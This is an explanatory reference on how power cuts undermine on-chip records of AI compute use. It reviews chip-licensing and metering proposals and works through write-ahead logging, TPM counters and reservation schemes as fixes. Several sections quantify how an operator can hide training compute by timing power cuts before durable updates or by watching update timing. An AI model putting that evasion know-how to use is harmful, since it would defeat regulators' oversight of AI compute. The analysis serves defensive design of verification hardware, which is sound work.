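# Power cuts and crash consistency in on-chip records of AI compute use

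## On-chip usage records and what a power cut does to them

An on-chip usage record is a record, stored on a chip, of how much computation the chip has done. Several groups of researchers have proposed building such records into AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, so that a regulator or treaty partner could check afterwards how much work the chips had done. The record may be a running total, a series of log entries, or both. A protected part of the chip, the recorder, measures the work and writes the record. The operator is whoever runs the chip and controls its electricity, host computer and external storage. The verifier is whoever later reads the record and compares it with a rule or an agreement.

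An operator who controls the electricity can cut it at any moment. Fast counters are held in memory that loses its contents without power, and copying their values into durable memory, which keeps them, takes time. A power cut between the work and the copy, or between two writes that belong together, can make the usage record wrong even if nobody has tampered with the recorder.

### What such records would be for

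Some laws impose duties based on how much computation a model's training uses. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) reviewed these rules in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that they rely on figures the developers report themselves. The EU, US and UK had no independent technical means of checking those figures.

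*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, called compute accounting, in which meters on the chip count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key to itself and shares the public key before measurement begins. It then signs each reading with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the reading came from that device. However, a valid signature does not prove that the reading covers all the work the chip has done, and a power cut can leave a validly signed reading that omits some of that work.

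Licensing schemes use the same count to stop the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licence in the form of a small signed file that names one chip and contains a licence serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz would use up in under eight days. When the chip accepts a licence, it stores the licence's serial number so that nobody can use the licence twice, then counts the allowance down and halts at zero. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body set the allowances, in FLOPs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more distributed variant, with thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block controls some logic that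 the chip needs to work and starts with an allowance of zero at power-on, so the operator loses any unused allowance in a power cut.

In the most ambitious proposal, a small, auditable "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe it in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. To count the operations used to train a model across many chips, each guarantee processor keeps a count for each session, which begins with a power cycle, a new session number and a count of zero. It attaches its full list of sessions and counts to any data it sends to another accelerator, and the receiver keeps the highest count it has received for each session. Keeping the sessions separate prevents double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does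 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would add the returning 3,000 to the original 2,000 and reach 5,000, whereas the list gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million sources, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

That tally measures how much work went into a given output, not how much work a given chip has done in its life. A power cut probably does less harm to the per-output tally, because it wipes the accelerator's data along with the count, and the count went with any data that left earlier. A lifetime total has no such protection, and O'Gara and colleagues want this kind of total, such as all the arithmetic operations a chip has ever performed, to persist across restarts. Petrie and Aarne design their session counts to start from zero, but they also ask for enough non-volatile memory to hold months of logs on the device.

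### What exists now

The performance counters in current accelerators already track many of the quantities a usage record would need, including floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. They exist mainly to help programmers find out why their code runs slowly. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these counters, so the counts can't serve as evidence against those users. In February 2026, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues reported in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even Nvidia's H100, a high-end data-centre accelerator, has no built-in sealed logging, and that privileged software on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. The accuracy of energy readings can also be uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy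 counter on the GA100, an earlier data-centre chip.

Petrie infers that the H100 must contain some secure non-volatile memory, because it checks its firmware at start-up and rejects versions older than a stored minimum. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. The 2024 licensing paper gives a rough guess of tens or hundreds of unused bits of eFuse, a memory made of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. If each fuse marks one event, a hundred fuses can record a hundred events, which might be enough for licences that last a month or two. The off-switch design sets aside about 2,000 bits of a similar one-way memory, made of antifuses, for daily licences over five years. Recording an entry every hour for the same period would take nearly 44,000 bits.

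In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. The rating covers three architectures: the scattered security blocks, the enclosed guarantee processor, and a cheaper adaptation of the existing performance counters, which Ansari considers the weakest against an adversary. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. Petrie and Aarne do mention one prototype, but it monitors an accelerator through high-resolution measurements of its power draw and does not keep a protected count of operations on the chip.

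### The parts of a usage record

The first part is a volatile counter, fast enough to keep up with the processor. It would sit in SRAM, the ordinary working memory inside a chip. Flash memory is too slow to hold the running count, and each write wears its cells a little, so the recorder copies the count into durable memory only from time to time. The recording interval is the time between one copy and the next.

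Suppose the recorder makes one log entry an hour. Entry *n* holds its own position *n*, the work *w*ₙ done since the previous entry, and a hash of that previous entry, a hash being a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the input changes. In symbols the recorder computes

*h*ₙ = H(*n*, *w*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

and attaches a tag, *t*ₙ = MAC(*K*, *h*ₙ), which nobody without the secret key *K* can produce. (A digital signature does the same job where the verifier should not hold the secret.) Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the hashes of all the entries after it, and anyone who wants to insert a new one needs the key.

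Hashes and tags cannot detect a log that ends too early, though. The first 400 entries of a 500-entry log pass every check, because they were once the whole log. Presenting an old but genuine state as the current one is called rollback. Petrie makes the same point about records of used licences, where a signature stops crude edits but not the reloading of a past state. The usual remedy is a monotonic counter inside the chip, a stored number that the hardware only allows to increase. If the counter is at 500 and the log ends at entry 400, the last 100 entries are missing.

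The verifier can then check each tag, recompute the chain of hashes, add up the *w*ₙ, and compare the position of the last entry with a counter value freshly signed by the chip. Only the key and the counter need scarce, well-protected memory. The log can go into larger, cheaper storage, even a disk that the operator owns. Petrie and Aarne ask for a similar split, with a secure non-volatile memory used to reveal changes to a bigger, partly untrusted one. However, every new entry now requires writes in two places, and the power can fail after the first.

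### What the operator controls

Power cuts are easiest to analyze if we assume that the recorder's logic works as designed, its keys stay secret, and the operator cannot rewrite its internal memory. The operator may still do anything outside the recorder, including cutting the power repeatedly and at chosen instants, dropping messages on their way to the disk, deleting log entries, and restoring an older copy of the log.

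These assumptions are generous. Monfared and colleagues list published attacks that have broken trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor that shield a program from the rest of the machine), and note that Nvidia places advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its own version. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Power cuts can therefore do at least as much damage to a real recorder as to the perfectly sound one assumed here.

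An operator who fears discovery might well prefer a power cut to these more sophisticated attacks, because it takes no laboratory, breaks no seal, and has an innocent explanation. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a distinction between attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, and those who do not care who knows. A power cut would suit the first two. Yet Petrie and Aarne do not list power cuts among the six kinds of attack in their appendix on threats. The closest is physical tampering to reset a FLOP counter.

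Writing an antifuse requires a high voltage, and Petrie notes in the off-switch paper that an attacker might disable the source of this voltage, which is outside the security block. The chip could then keep computing without advancing its counter, unless its designers had made computing conditional on a successful write. A battery inside the enclosure would give the operator less control over the chip's power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest one, though mainly to keep tamper sensors running, and add that designers would have to guard against its removal.

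### Three kinds of damage

Take the hourly recorder again, with a log that ends at entry 500 and a counter that stands at 500.

Work can go missing from the record. The operator cuts the power 59 minutes after entry 500, and 59 minutes of computing appear nowhere.

A power cut can leave two valid entries for the same position in the record. Suppose the recorder writes entry 501 to the disk and the power fails before the counter advances from 500. After the restart, the recorder finds the counter at 500 and issues a different entry 501. Both entries carry genuine tags, so an operator who has kept copies can show a different one to each of two verifiers, or show everyone the one that records less work.

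A power cut can also leave a chip unable to accept its own record. If the counter moves to 501 first and the power fails before entry 501 reaches the disk, the log is one entry short after the restart. A strict recorder can't distinguish this from deliberate deletion by the operator, so it halts, and the chip is unusable until somebody intervenes. Honest operators would suffer most from this, since a cheat gains nothing from a disabled chip. But each disabled chip gives people a reason to add an override that lets the recorder accept a short log, and an operator who wants to roll back the log needs that same override.

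### What the chip proposals leave open

The proposals all require on-chip memory that survives a power cut and resists tampering. Petrie says that without it, a chip loses the unused part of its licence whenever it powers off. The proposals give much less detail about what should happen when the power fails at a bad moment.

O'Gara and colleagues go furthest, telling designers to consider "adversarial timing of power loss" and sketching several ways to build a monotonic counter. A capacitor could hold enough charge for the chip to copy the count from SRAM to flash when the supply drops. Without a capacitor, the chip could write to flash at every increment, or round the count up by a fixed amount at each start. They reject writing at every increment for quantities that change quickly, such as arithmetic operations, because flash is too slow and would wear out. For these, they settle on saving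 the count at regular intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor for sudden cuts.

This is sensible, but it concerns only a single number. O'Gara and colleagues do not discuss how to keep a counter and a log in agreement, or what the recorder should do if the two disagree after a restart. They also do not discuss a flash write that stops halfway, or what a verifier should make of a chip that has rounded up forty times in a month. Petrie and Aarne mention failure only in passing, when they remark that accelerators that go offline unexpectedly would complicate any count compiled across a whole cluster. No published design for AI chips appears to answer these questions. Designers of secure logs, trusted processors, storage systems and regulated recorders have dealt with them for longer, and most of the available evidence comes from their work, so applying it to AI accelerators requires inference.

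## Power loss between doing work and recording it

A chip finishes a piece of work some time before its usage record shows it. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two large matrices as one step in training a model. A meter adds the operations to the running count in SRAM, and at the next scheduled update the recorder copies the count into durable memory and issues a log entry. The product stays in the accelerator's own memory, which also needs power, until the operator's software copies it to the host computer or another machine. The effect of a power cut depends on which of these steps have finished.

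| When the power fails | The result | The usage record |
|---|---|---|
| During the multiplication | Gone | Omits the work |
| After the meter has counted the work, with the result still on the chip | Gone | Omits the work |
| After the result has left the chip, before the count is durable | Safe with the operator | Omits the work |
| During the copy to durable memory | Safe, if already saved | May hold a damaged value |
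| After the count is durable, before the log entry reaches storage | Safe, if already saved | Counter and log disagree |
| After both writes | Safe, if already saved | Complete |

To keep work out of the record, the operator needs the result to leave the chip before the updated count becomes durable. The unrecorded window is the time between when the chip does the work and when the updated count becomes durable.

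Secure logging software can also lose data it has received but not yet written to disk. *SGX-Log* (Karande, Bauman and colleagues, 2017) describes a log server that runs inside an enclave, a region of memory that Intel processors shield from the rest of the machine. The server collects messages in a buffer inside the enclave and encrypts them to disk a block at a time, because handling each message separately would be slower. A power cut destroys whatever is in the buffer. The server can detect this afterwards because it sets a failure flag when it starts and clears the flag only in an orderly shutdown. But it can't recover the messages, and Karande and colleagues conclude that this would require hardware that can seal the data while the power is failing.

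Nvidia's accelerators already keep some counts in volatile memory and others in durable memory, though for maintenance rather than as evidence. According to Nvidia's *Field Value Enums*, a reference for programmers, the energy total covers only the time since the driver was last reloaded, while memory errors have both a volatile count and a persistent one. Nvidia's *Change Log* for the same software library lists a newer reading for the total number of seconds a GPU has had its driver loaded. This reading appears to be part of an object called BBX, short for "blackbox" according to Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_last_bbx_flush_time*. Software can look up when the chip last flushed this object to on-board storage and how many microseconds the flush took. Nvidia does not state the interval between flushes, which determines how much a power cut can erase.

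### How much work a cut can hide

The derivations below are this reference's own. Let *r* be the largest number of operations the chip can perform in a second, and *T* the recording interval in seconds. Just after a durable update, no work is unrecorded. The unrecorded amount then grows by at most *r* each second until the next update brings it back to zero, so it never exceeds *rT*. A cut just before an update hides nearly the whole of that amount, and *N* unclean shutdowns can hide at most *NrT* between them. (If the copy itself takes long enough to matter, its duration belongs in *T*.)

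The running example is a chip with *r* = 10¹⁵ operations a second and *T* = 60 seconds. One cut hides at most 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so it would take about 170 million such cuts to hide 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold.

However, the operator can cut the power again and again. The recording interval starts afresh at each power-on, and if every run ends before its first durable update, the durable total never moves. All the work then goes unrecorded, for as long as the operator cares to continue. The operator pays for this in idle time. If the chip needs *D* seconds after each cut before it does useful work again, it works for *T* seconds out of every *T* + *D*, and its hidden throughput as a share of normal is

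*T* / (*T* + *D*).

With *D* = 300 seconds, the example chip can work unrecorded at one sixth of its normal speed. If the recorder saves the count every second, that falls to 1/301 of normal speed, or about 0.3%. If it saves the count every hour, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, an operator who managed to disable the backup capacitor could hide 3,600 seconds of work in every 3,900 seconds, or 92% of normal speed.

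At full speed, ten thousand of the example chips perform 10²⁵ operations, the scale of a large training run, in about 12 days. If the operator cut power before each record was written, the chips could do the same work unrecorded in 12 and a half days with hourly recording, 69 days with one-minute recording, and nine and a half years with one-second recording. A one-minute interval would therefore only delay a patient operator with plenty of chips, while a one-second interval makes the method close to useless for large training runs.

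A designer can also choose a tolerable share *f* and solve for the interval, *T* = *fD* / (1 − *f*). Holding the hidden share to 1% with a five-minute restart requires an update about every three seconds, or more than 50 million durable writes over five years. Updating after a fixed quantity of work, instead of a fixed time, would reduce wear on the memory whenever the chip is idle, and one cut could then hide at most that quantity.

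### Unpredictable recording times

On a fixed schedule the operator knows when to cut. The recorder could instead choose its update times at random, so that in any short moment *dt* the chance of an update is *dt*/*T*, however long ago the last one was. Intervals with this property are called memoryless, and their average length is *T*. The chance of getting through a time *t* with no update is the chance of getting through every short moment in it, (1 − *dt*/*T*) multiplied by itself *t*/*dt* times, which approaches

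*e*^(−*t*/*T*)

as the moments become shorter.

For the example chip, a 60-second run has a 37% chance of not being recorded in the durable total, and a five-minute run has a 0.7% chance. Ten 60-second runs in a row would all go unrecorded about once in 22,000 attempts. If the chip recorded on a fixed schedule, the operator could keep such runs out of the total indefinitely. Random timing therefore works against anyone who needs the total to stay exactly the same.

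Random update timing is much less effective against an operator who only wants the total to be too low. Suppose the operator can't tell when updates happen and cuts the power after a time *t* in every run. The unrecorded time at the cut averages *T*(1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*)), so the hidden share of normal throughput is this average divided by *t* + *D*. The share peaks at 12%, for runs of about two minutes, compared with 17% on the fixed schedule.

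If the operator can see the updates, random timing makes matters slightly worse. The operator then waits for a gap of some length *a* without an update, and only then cuts. Such a gap takes *T*(*e*^(*a*/*T*) − 1) seconds to arrive on average, and the hidden share becomes

*a* / (*T*(*e*^(*a*/*T*) − 1) + *D*).

For the example chip, this peaks at 18% with a gap of about 103 seconds. The operator may well find it easy to see the updates. If every update sends a log entry to a disk the operator owns, the operator only has to watch for the entry to arrive, and even an update that stays on the chip might show up in the power draw.

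Random timing also hurts honest operators, because it removes the firm limit of *rT* on the work a crash can lose. An accidental crash at a random moment loses *rT*/2 of work on average under fixed intervals. Under memoryless intervals the average is *rT*, and a single crash can lose any amount. Capping the interval would restore a limit, but the operator could then exploit the cap. A shorter interval helps in every case, while random timing is worth having only where updates are invisible from outside.

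### What a power cut costs the operator

The five-minute restart in the example is an assumption, and real restart times vary widely. A power cut wipes the accelerator's memory, including the model's weights and the other values needed to continue training. The operator must therefore save a copy of this data, called a checkpoint, before each cut and load it afterwards. Engineers have measured both steps closely because large training runs often fail by accident.

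Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that restarting a job on roughly 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even after much work to shorten it. Setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU stops the whole job, so an operator who wants to cut the power might as well cut it on every chip at once and restart the job only once.

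Restart time seems to depend more on engineering effort than on cluster size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that loading checkpoints and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average when training a 102-billion-parameter model on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports 150 seconds for an ordinary restart from a checkpoint, but for a model of only 2.3 billion parameters on 64 machines. The time to rebuild communication between GPUs varies just as much. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which it reached 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, far longer than Meta needed for eight times as many.

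The table applies the formula *T*/(*T* + *D*) to these restart times.

| Restart time *D* | Hidden share, *T* = 1 hour | *T* = 60 s | *T* = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 s (*PHOENIX*, from a checkpoint) | 96% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 300 s (example chip) | 92% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 600 s (Salpekar and colleagues) | 86% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1,980 s (Lablup, loading only) | 65% | 3% | 0.05% |

A deliberate cut would probably waste less time than the accidents behind these figures. After an accident, engineers may have to find and replace the faulty machine, and at Meta finding replacement GPUs alone could take up to five minutes. The job must then repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. Lablup found that 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours each this way, with checkpoints 1.4 to 3.3 hours apart. An operator who plans the cut has no fault to find and can save a checkpoint just beforehand.

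The operator might also be able to cut power to the accelerators while leaving the host computers running. Lablup found that each checkpoint went from GPU memory to a buffer in the host's memory, and then to shared storage. A copy in the host's memory would survive such a cut, and the restart could read from it directly. Lablup saw some restarts reuse data the previous session had left in host memory. None of these measurements covered a cut to the accelerators alone, so how short *D* could become in that case is unknown.

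Saving the checkpoint also takes time. If the save takes *s* seconds and the chip can do no other useful work during it, the hidden share falls to (*T* − *s*)/(*T* + *D*). Lablup estimates that a save takes 18 to 32 seconds. With an 18-second save, the example chip's hidden share drops from 17% to 12%. Other measurements are a little lower. *PHOENIX* reports 8.9 seconds for its small model, and *TierCheck* (2026) reports 11.5 to 20 seconds for the existing systems it tested with 40-billion-parameter models.

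If the recording interval is shorter than the time needed to save a checkpoint, the operator can't finish saving a full one before the first durable update. The record will then already include part of the work behind any training progress worth keeping. An interval of a few seconds would be shorter than all of the save times above. This is probably a better reason to choose a short interval than the ratio of *T* to *D*, but it does not apply to every kind of work. A chip used to answer users' questions sends out small results continuously and has no training state to save, so after a power cut it only needs to reload the model.

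Checkpoints will also get faster, because accidental failures waste a lot of compute and many researchers are working on quicker recovery. *Checkmate* (2025) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure wasted 4,096 GPU-hours on average. It proposes a way to save the model's state at every training step without slowing training. *PHOENIX* reports recoveries of about 30 seconds with a technique it calls hot-swapping, and Salpekar and colleagues cut Meta's 10-minute stall to three minutes by restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the failure. Some of these gains may depend on other machines staying up, and those would not help an operator who cuts power to everything at once. Still, if a recorder is safe only because restarts take 10 minutes, a software update could make it unsafe. The chip's designer controls *T* but not such updates.

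### Why rollback protection leaves the window open

A monotonic counter, the usual remedy for rollback, does not prevent or reveal the loss of work done in the unrecorded window. If the example chip loses power 59 seconds after its last update, the newest durable total is the one from that update, so the counter matches the log and every signature is valid.

Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) make this point about disks in *ROLLBACCINE*. Their system copies disk writes to other machines, so that a protected program can recover its data after a rollback, in which someone replaces the disk's contents with an older version. Their example is a short program that allows ten guesses at a PIN. For each guess, the program reads a count from disk, adds one, and refuses to continue if the count has passed ten. Otherwise it writes the new count back, forces the operating system to put it on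 the disk at once, and only then checks the guess. Without Rollbaccine, an attacker could still crash the machine, restore the disk as it was before the count went up, and guess again without limit.

Chu and colleagues then remove the line that forces the count onto the disk. The new count now stays in volatile memory for a while, and an attacker who crashes the machine before it is written gets a guess that isn't counted. Nobody has altered the disk or restored an old copy, so there is no rollback to detect. Chu and colleagues define rollback resistance to mean that the program always recovers to a state it could have reached without a rollback attack. Recovering with the old count meets this definition, because a crash alone can keep the new count from reaching the disk.

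The PIN program avoids this gap by saving the count to durable storage before it gives an answer. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can't write to flash before each one, so it would have to record operations in larger batches before performing them.

The iPhone seems to have had a similar flaw. Chell (2015), in *Apple iOS Hardware Assisted Screenlock Bruteforce*, examined a cheap device from the phone repair trade that guessed iPhone passcodes, and found that it worked even on phones set to erase themselves after ten wrong attempts. His initial analysis was that the device cut the phone's power after each wrong guess, before the phone had stored the failed attempt in flash. Schneier (2015), in *Brute-Forcing iPhone PINs*, relays an account of the same mechanism. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 8.1.1* confirms that the limit on attempts was not enforced "in some circumstances"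 and that an update fixed this, but does not mention power cuts. Chell thought this might be the same flaw but had not confirmed it.

The phone also had a restart time like *D*. Each guess took about 40 seconds, mostly because the phone had to restart, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take up to 111 hours. This slowed a thief but was no real obstacle. Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, later used a true rollback to get past the same kind of limit, removing an iPhone's flash chip and restoring its earlier contents from a copy. A monotonic counter outside the flash chip could have exposed this rollback, but it would not have stopped the power-cut attack that Chell described unless the phone had advanced the counter before checking each guess.

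## Recording or charging for work before it runs

File systems and databases also have to survive power cuts, and many do so by writing down a change in full before making any part of it. This rule is called write-ahead ordering. MIT's lecture notes *Crash Recovery, Logging* (2025) explain it using xv6, a small operating system for teaching.

Creating an empty file in xv6 changes three blocks on the disk: the file's own record, the directory's list of names, and the directory's own record. If the power failed after one or two of these writes, the disk would contradict itself. xv6 therefore works in four steps:

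1. Log: it writes copies of all three new blocks to a reserved area of the disk.
2. Commit: it writes the number of logged blocks into the log's header.
3. Install: it writes the three blocks to their proper places.
4. Clear: it sets the number in the header back to zero.

After a power cut, xv6 reads the header. If it holds a zero, the log may be incomplete, so xv6 ignores the log, and the disk looks as if nobody had tried to create the file. Otherwise the log is complete, and xv6 copies the logged blocks into place again. This step, called the replay, is safe to repeat because the copies are the same every time. The scheme needs eight disk writes instead of three. It also assumes that the header write happens completely or not at all, which real memory does not always guarantee.

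The order of writes matters even without a log. If a system loses power after writing a new file's record but before writing its directory entry, the unused record wastes a little space. If it writes the directory entry first, the entry points to a record that is still marked as free and may be given to another file. A designer who can't prevent half-finished updates can at least choose the order that does less harm. With a usage record, a power cut can leave out work that ran if the system records work afterward, or count work that never ran if it records work beforehand.

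### Why a recorder cannot replay computation

xv6 can replay a change because its log contains the finished blocks. A log entry stating that a chip is about to multiply two matrices does not contain the product. To finish the job, the chip would have to run it again, and its inputs disappeared with the power. The recorder can't cancel the job either, since some of the results may already have left the chip. It doesn't even know how far the job got, because the only exact count was in volatile memory.

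An entry made in advance therefore gives only an upper limit on the work done before the cut. If the recorder counts the uncertain part as not done, the operator can save the results, cut the power and avoid being charged for the work. The operator gains nothing from the timing of the cut if that part is counted as done. When the operator may be hostile, the recorder should therefore charge for the whole uncertain part, and the designer should keep that part small.

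### Intent and completion entries

One way to apply this to a chip is to log each job twice:

1. The operator's software gives the recorder a maximum size for the job, in operations.
2. The recorder writes an intent entry containing the job's name and maximum, and waits until the entry is durable.
3. The recorder lets the job start, and stops it if it reaches the maximum.
4. When the job ends, the recorder writes a completion entry with the measured amount of work.

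Suppose the maximum is 10¹⁸ operations, about 17 minutes of work for the example chip. If the power fails partway, the log has an intent entry but no completion entry. The verifier then knows which job stopped and that the chip did at most 10¹⁸ operations on it.

Without the hard stop in step 3, the operator could declare a maximum of one operation and run for a week. The operator has to declare the maximum because a recorder can't in general work out from a program how long it will run. Honest operators would probably declare generous maximums so that their jobs don't stop early, which would make an unfinished entry less informative.

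Short jobs also need too many writes. Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), small security chips common in PCs, took 34 to 82 milliseconds for each write to durable memory when Parno, Lorch and colleagues tested them for *Memoir*, a 2011 system for protecting a program's stored state. At the slowest speed, two writes per job take about 165 milliseconds, so a job would have to last more than 16 seconds to keep the delay below 1%. But if the operator declares a month of training as one job, a single power cut leaves the record of the whole month uncertain.

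The recorder could save a write by combining each completion entry with the next intent entry. It could also divide all work into equal portions, whatever program the operator is running. With both changes, the recorder would use a system of reservations, in which each entry marks one portion as complete and reserves the next.

### Reservations

A reservation is a fixed amount of work, *Q*, that the recorder adds to the durable total before the chip may perform it. The procedure is:

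1. The recorder raises the durable total by *Q* and waits for the write to finish.
2. The chip works while the recorder counts operations in volatile memory.
3. When the chip has used up *Q*, it stops until the recorder has made another reservation durable.
4. At an orderly shutdown, the recorder also stores the exact amount of work done.
5. At the next start, the recorder resumes from that exact amount if it has one for the latest reservation. Otherwise it resumes from the durable total.

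Let *A* be the work actually done and *C* the durable total. Until the first unclean shutdown,

*C* − *Q* ≤ *A* ≤ *C*,

because the chip can't go past *C*, and the recorder raises *C* only when the chip has reached it. After a power cut the recorder continues from *C*, so it overstates the work by *C* − *A*, which is at most *Q*. Each further unclean shutdown adds at most *Q* more. After *N* of them the record is too high by at most *NQ*, plus whatever remains of the reservation in progress, and it is never too low.

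If *Q* equals *rT*, the most work the chip can do in one recording interval, reservations need as many writes as saving the count after the work. The largest possible error per power cut is also the same size, but it is an overcount rather than an undercount. With 60-second reservations, an operator who cuts the example chip's power every minute can no longer run it unrecorded at a sixth of its normal speed, and still loses five minutes to every restart.

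A monotonic counter can't go down, so the recorder can't lower it to give back the unused part of a reservation. It can instead number its reservations and store the exact amount *A* beside the number of the latest one. The next reservation then raises the total to *A* + *Q*, which is never below the old total *C*. An exact amount is valid only until the next reservation, so the recorder uses the number to check that the amount is current. If it used an old amount after a later crash, all the work done since that amount was stored would be missing from the record.

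Waiting for an 82-millisecond write every minute would slow the chip by about 0.14%. The recorder could avoid the wait by starting each write slightly early, which would raise the maximum overcharge by about the same percentage.

### Counters that jump forward

TPMs already have counters that work in much the same way. *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the Trusted Computing Group's industry specification for TPMs, describes "orderly" counters for values that change too often for durable memory. The TPM keeps the current count in RAM and copies it to durable memory at every orderly shutdown, and whenever a fixed number of the count's lowest binary digits roll over to zero. With 12 such digits, this happens every 4,096 counts. After an unclean shutdown, the TPM starts by setting all of these digits to one, which gives the highest value the count could have reached before the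 next copy.

In the specification's example, written here in decimal, the TPM reads a stored value of 95,137 after losing power and sets the counter to 98,303. The TPM would have saved the next copy at 98,304, so the true count was between 95,137 and 98,303, and the TPM uses the highest possible value. The count is too high by at most 3,166 in this example, and by at most 4,095 in general.

A reservation stores the higher value beforehand, whereas a TPM stores the lower one and adds the difference at start-up. Both limit the error in the same way, as long as the count can't pass the point where the next copy is due. The Trusted Computing Group's *NV Increment* (2014), reference code for raising a counter, enforces that condition. When an increment would roll the digits over, the code first checks that durable memory is available, and returns an error if it isn't. An AI chip would have to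 stop its arithmetic as well as its counting if a write failed.

The jump stops one short of the value that triggers the next durable write, so that repeated crashes without an increment between them don't raise the count. If the TPM loses power again before an increment, it reads the same stored value at the next start and returns to 98,303. A single increment takes the counter to 98,304 and triggers a durable write. If the power then fails, the counter jumps to 102,399.

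Each manufacturer chooses the number of digits, from 1 to 32. A TPM header file in iPXE, open-source software for starting computers over a network, sets it to 8, which limits the jump to 255. If one count on the example chip stood for 10¹² operations, 16 digits would give a durable copy about every 66 seconds. Chromium's *tpm2* code also sets the low digits to one after an unclean shutdown, unless the chip has preserved the counter's state. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a version from March 2025, which is newer than the 2019 specification.

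The TPM's clock, by contrast, falls back after an unclean shutdown. The TPM copies the clock's value to durable memory at intervals of up to 70 minutes and resumes from the last copy. The Trusted Computing Group warns that an attacker can use this to make time "stop" for an object, such as a key, that should expire on a certain date. The attacker turns the machine on briefly, uses the object, and cuts the power before the next copy. An operator could stop a usage record from advancing in the same way if it saves its count only after the work. The TPM partly compensates by marking clock readings that may be repeats and by counting restarts separately. The specification suggests, for example, a policy that allows access for 20 minutes or two reboots.

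### Memory wear

Smaller reservations reduce the overcharge but need more writes. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so reservations worth 60 seconds of work require about 2.6 million writes if the chip is always busy. Parno and colleagues put the lifetime of a TPM's durable memory at about 100,000 writes, which one write a second would use up in less than 28 hours. If the memory lasts for *E* writes and the recorder rotates through *m* separate locations, the shortest reservation that survives five years is

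158 million seconds / (*mE*).

| Reservation, in working time | Writes in five years | Locations needed at 100,000 writes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 158 million | 1,578 |
| 60 seconds | 2.6 million | 27 |
| 26 minutes | 100,000 | 1 |

With a single location, the designer would thus have to use reservations of about 26 minutes. At eight bytes per location, 60-second reservations need 216 bytes, and one-second reservations need about 13 kilobytes. When Parno and colleagues were writing, the TPM specification required only 1,280 bytes in total, but 13 kilobytes should not be much for an accelerator if its designer can protect that memory from the operator. Flash memory complicates the calculation because it erases cells in blocks, so locations in the same block may wear out together.

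The figure of 100,000 writes is 15 years old and applies to an inexpensive security chip. Endurance varies between types of memory, and under the newer TPM specification, each manufacturer decides how often software may write. An AI chip's designer would need to use the endurance of that chip's memory in the formula. For example, memory that withstands ten times as many writes allows reservations a tenth as large.

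The operator might also wear out the memory on purpose by repeatedly restarting the chip. This would disable the record if the chip keeps working after a write fails. If the chip stops instead, the operator only destroys a valuable chip.

### Licences that disappear with the power

One-time memory, such as fuses, requires much larger reservations. If each reservation uses up one of 2,000 bits, it has to last about 22 hours for the bits to cover five years. The licensing schemes work on this scale.

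In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip stores a licence's serial number before it raises the allowance. This is write-ahead ordering, and the licence is in effect a large reservation. The chip loses any unused allowance at power-off, even in an orderly shutdown, so a power cut one day into Petrie's example eight-day licence wastes almost seven days of permitted work. Petrie suggests larger licences for chips with only a few spare fuses, but each power cut would then waste more permitted work.

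The chip could store several unused licences and start on the next one immediately after a crash. The regulator would still have to decide whether to replace the allowance lost in the crash. It can't tell whether the operator had used one day of the licence or seven, so replacing it would let operators claim a crash after doing nearly all the permitted work. If the regulator counts every licence as fully used, its own list of licences gives an upper limit on the chip's work, without any record from the chip.

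The off-switch design is stricter about restarts. Each security block generates a new random number at every power-on, and Petrie requires a fresh licence for that number before the block will work. After a power cut, the block must therefore send a request to the licensing authority and wait for a reply. This might take seconds in ordinary conditions, but if the network is down, Petrie's fallbacks include satellite links and carrying storage devices by hand. The delay makes repeated cuts less attractive to someone trying to cheat, and the authority can see the request that follows each cut.

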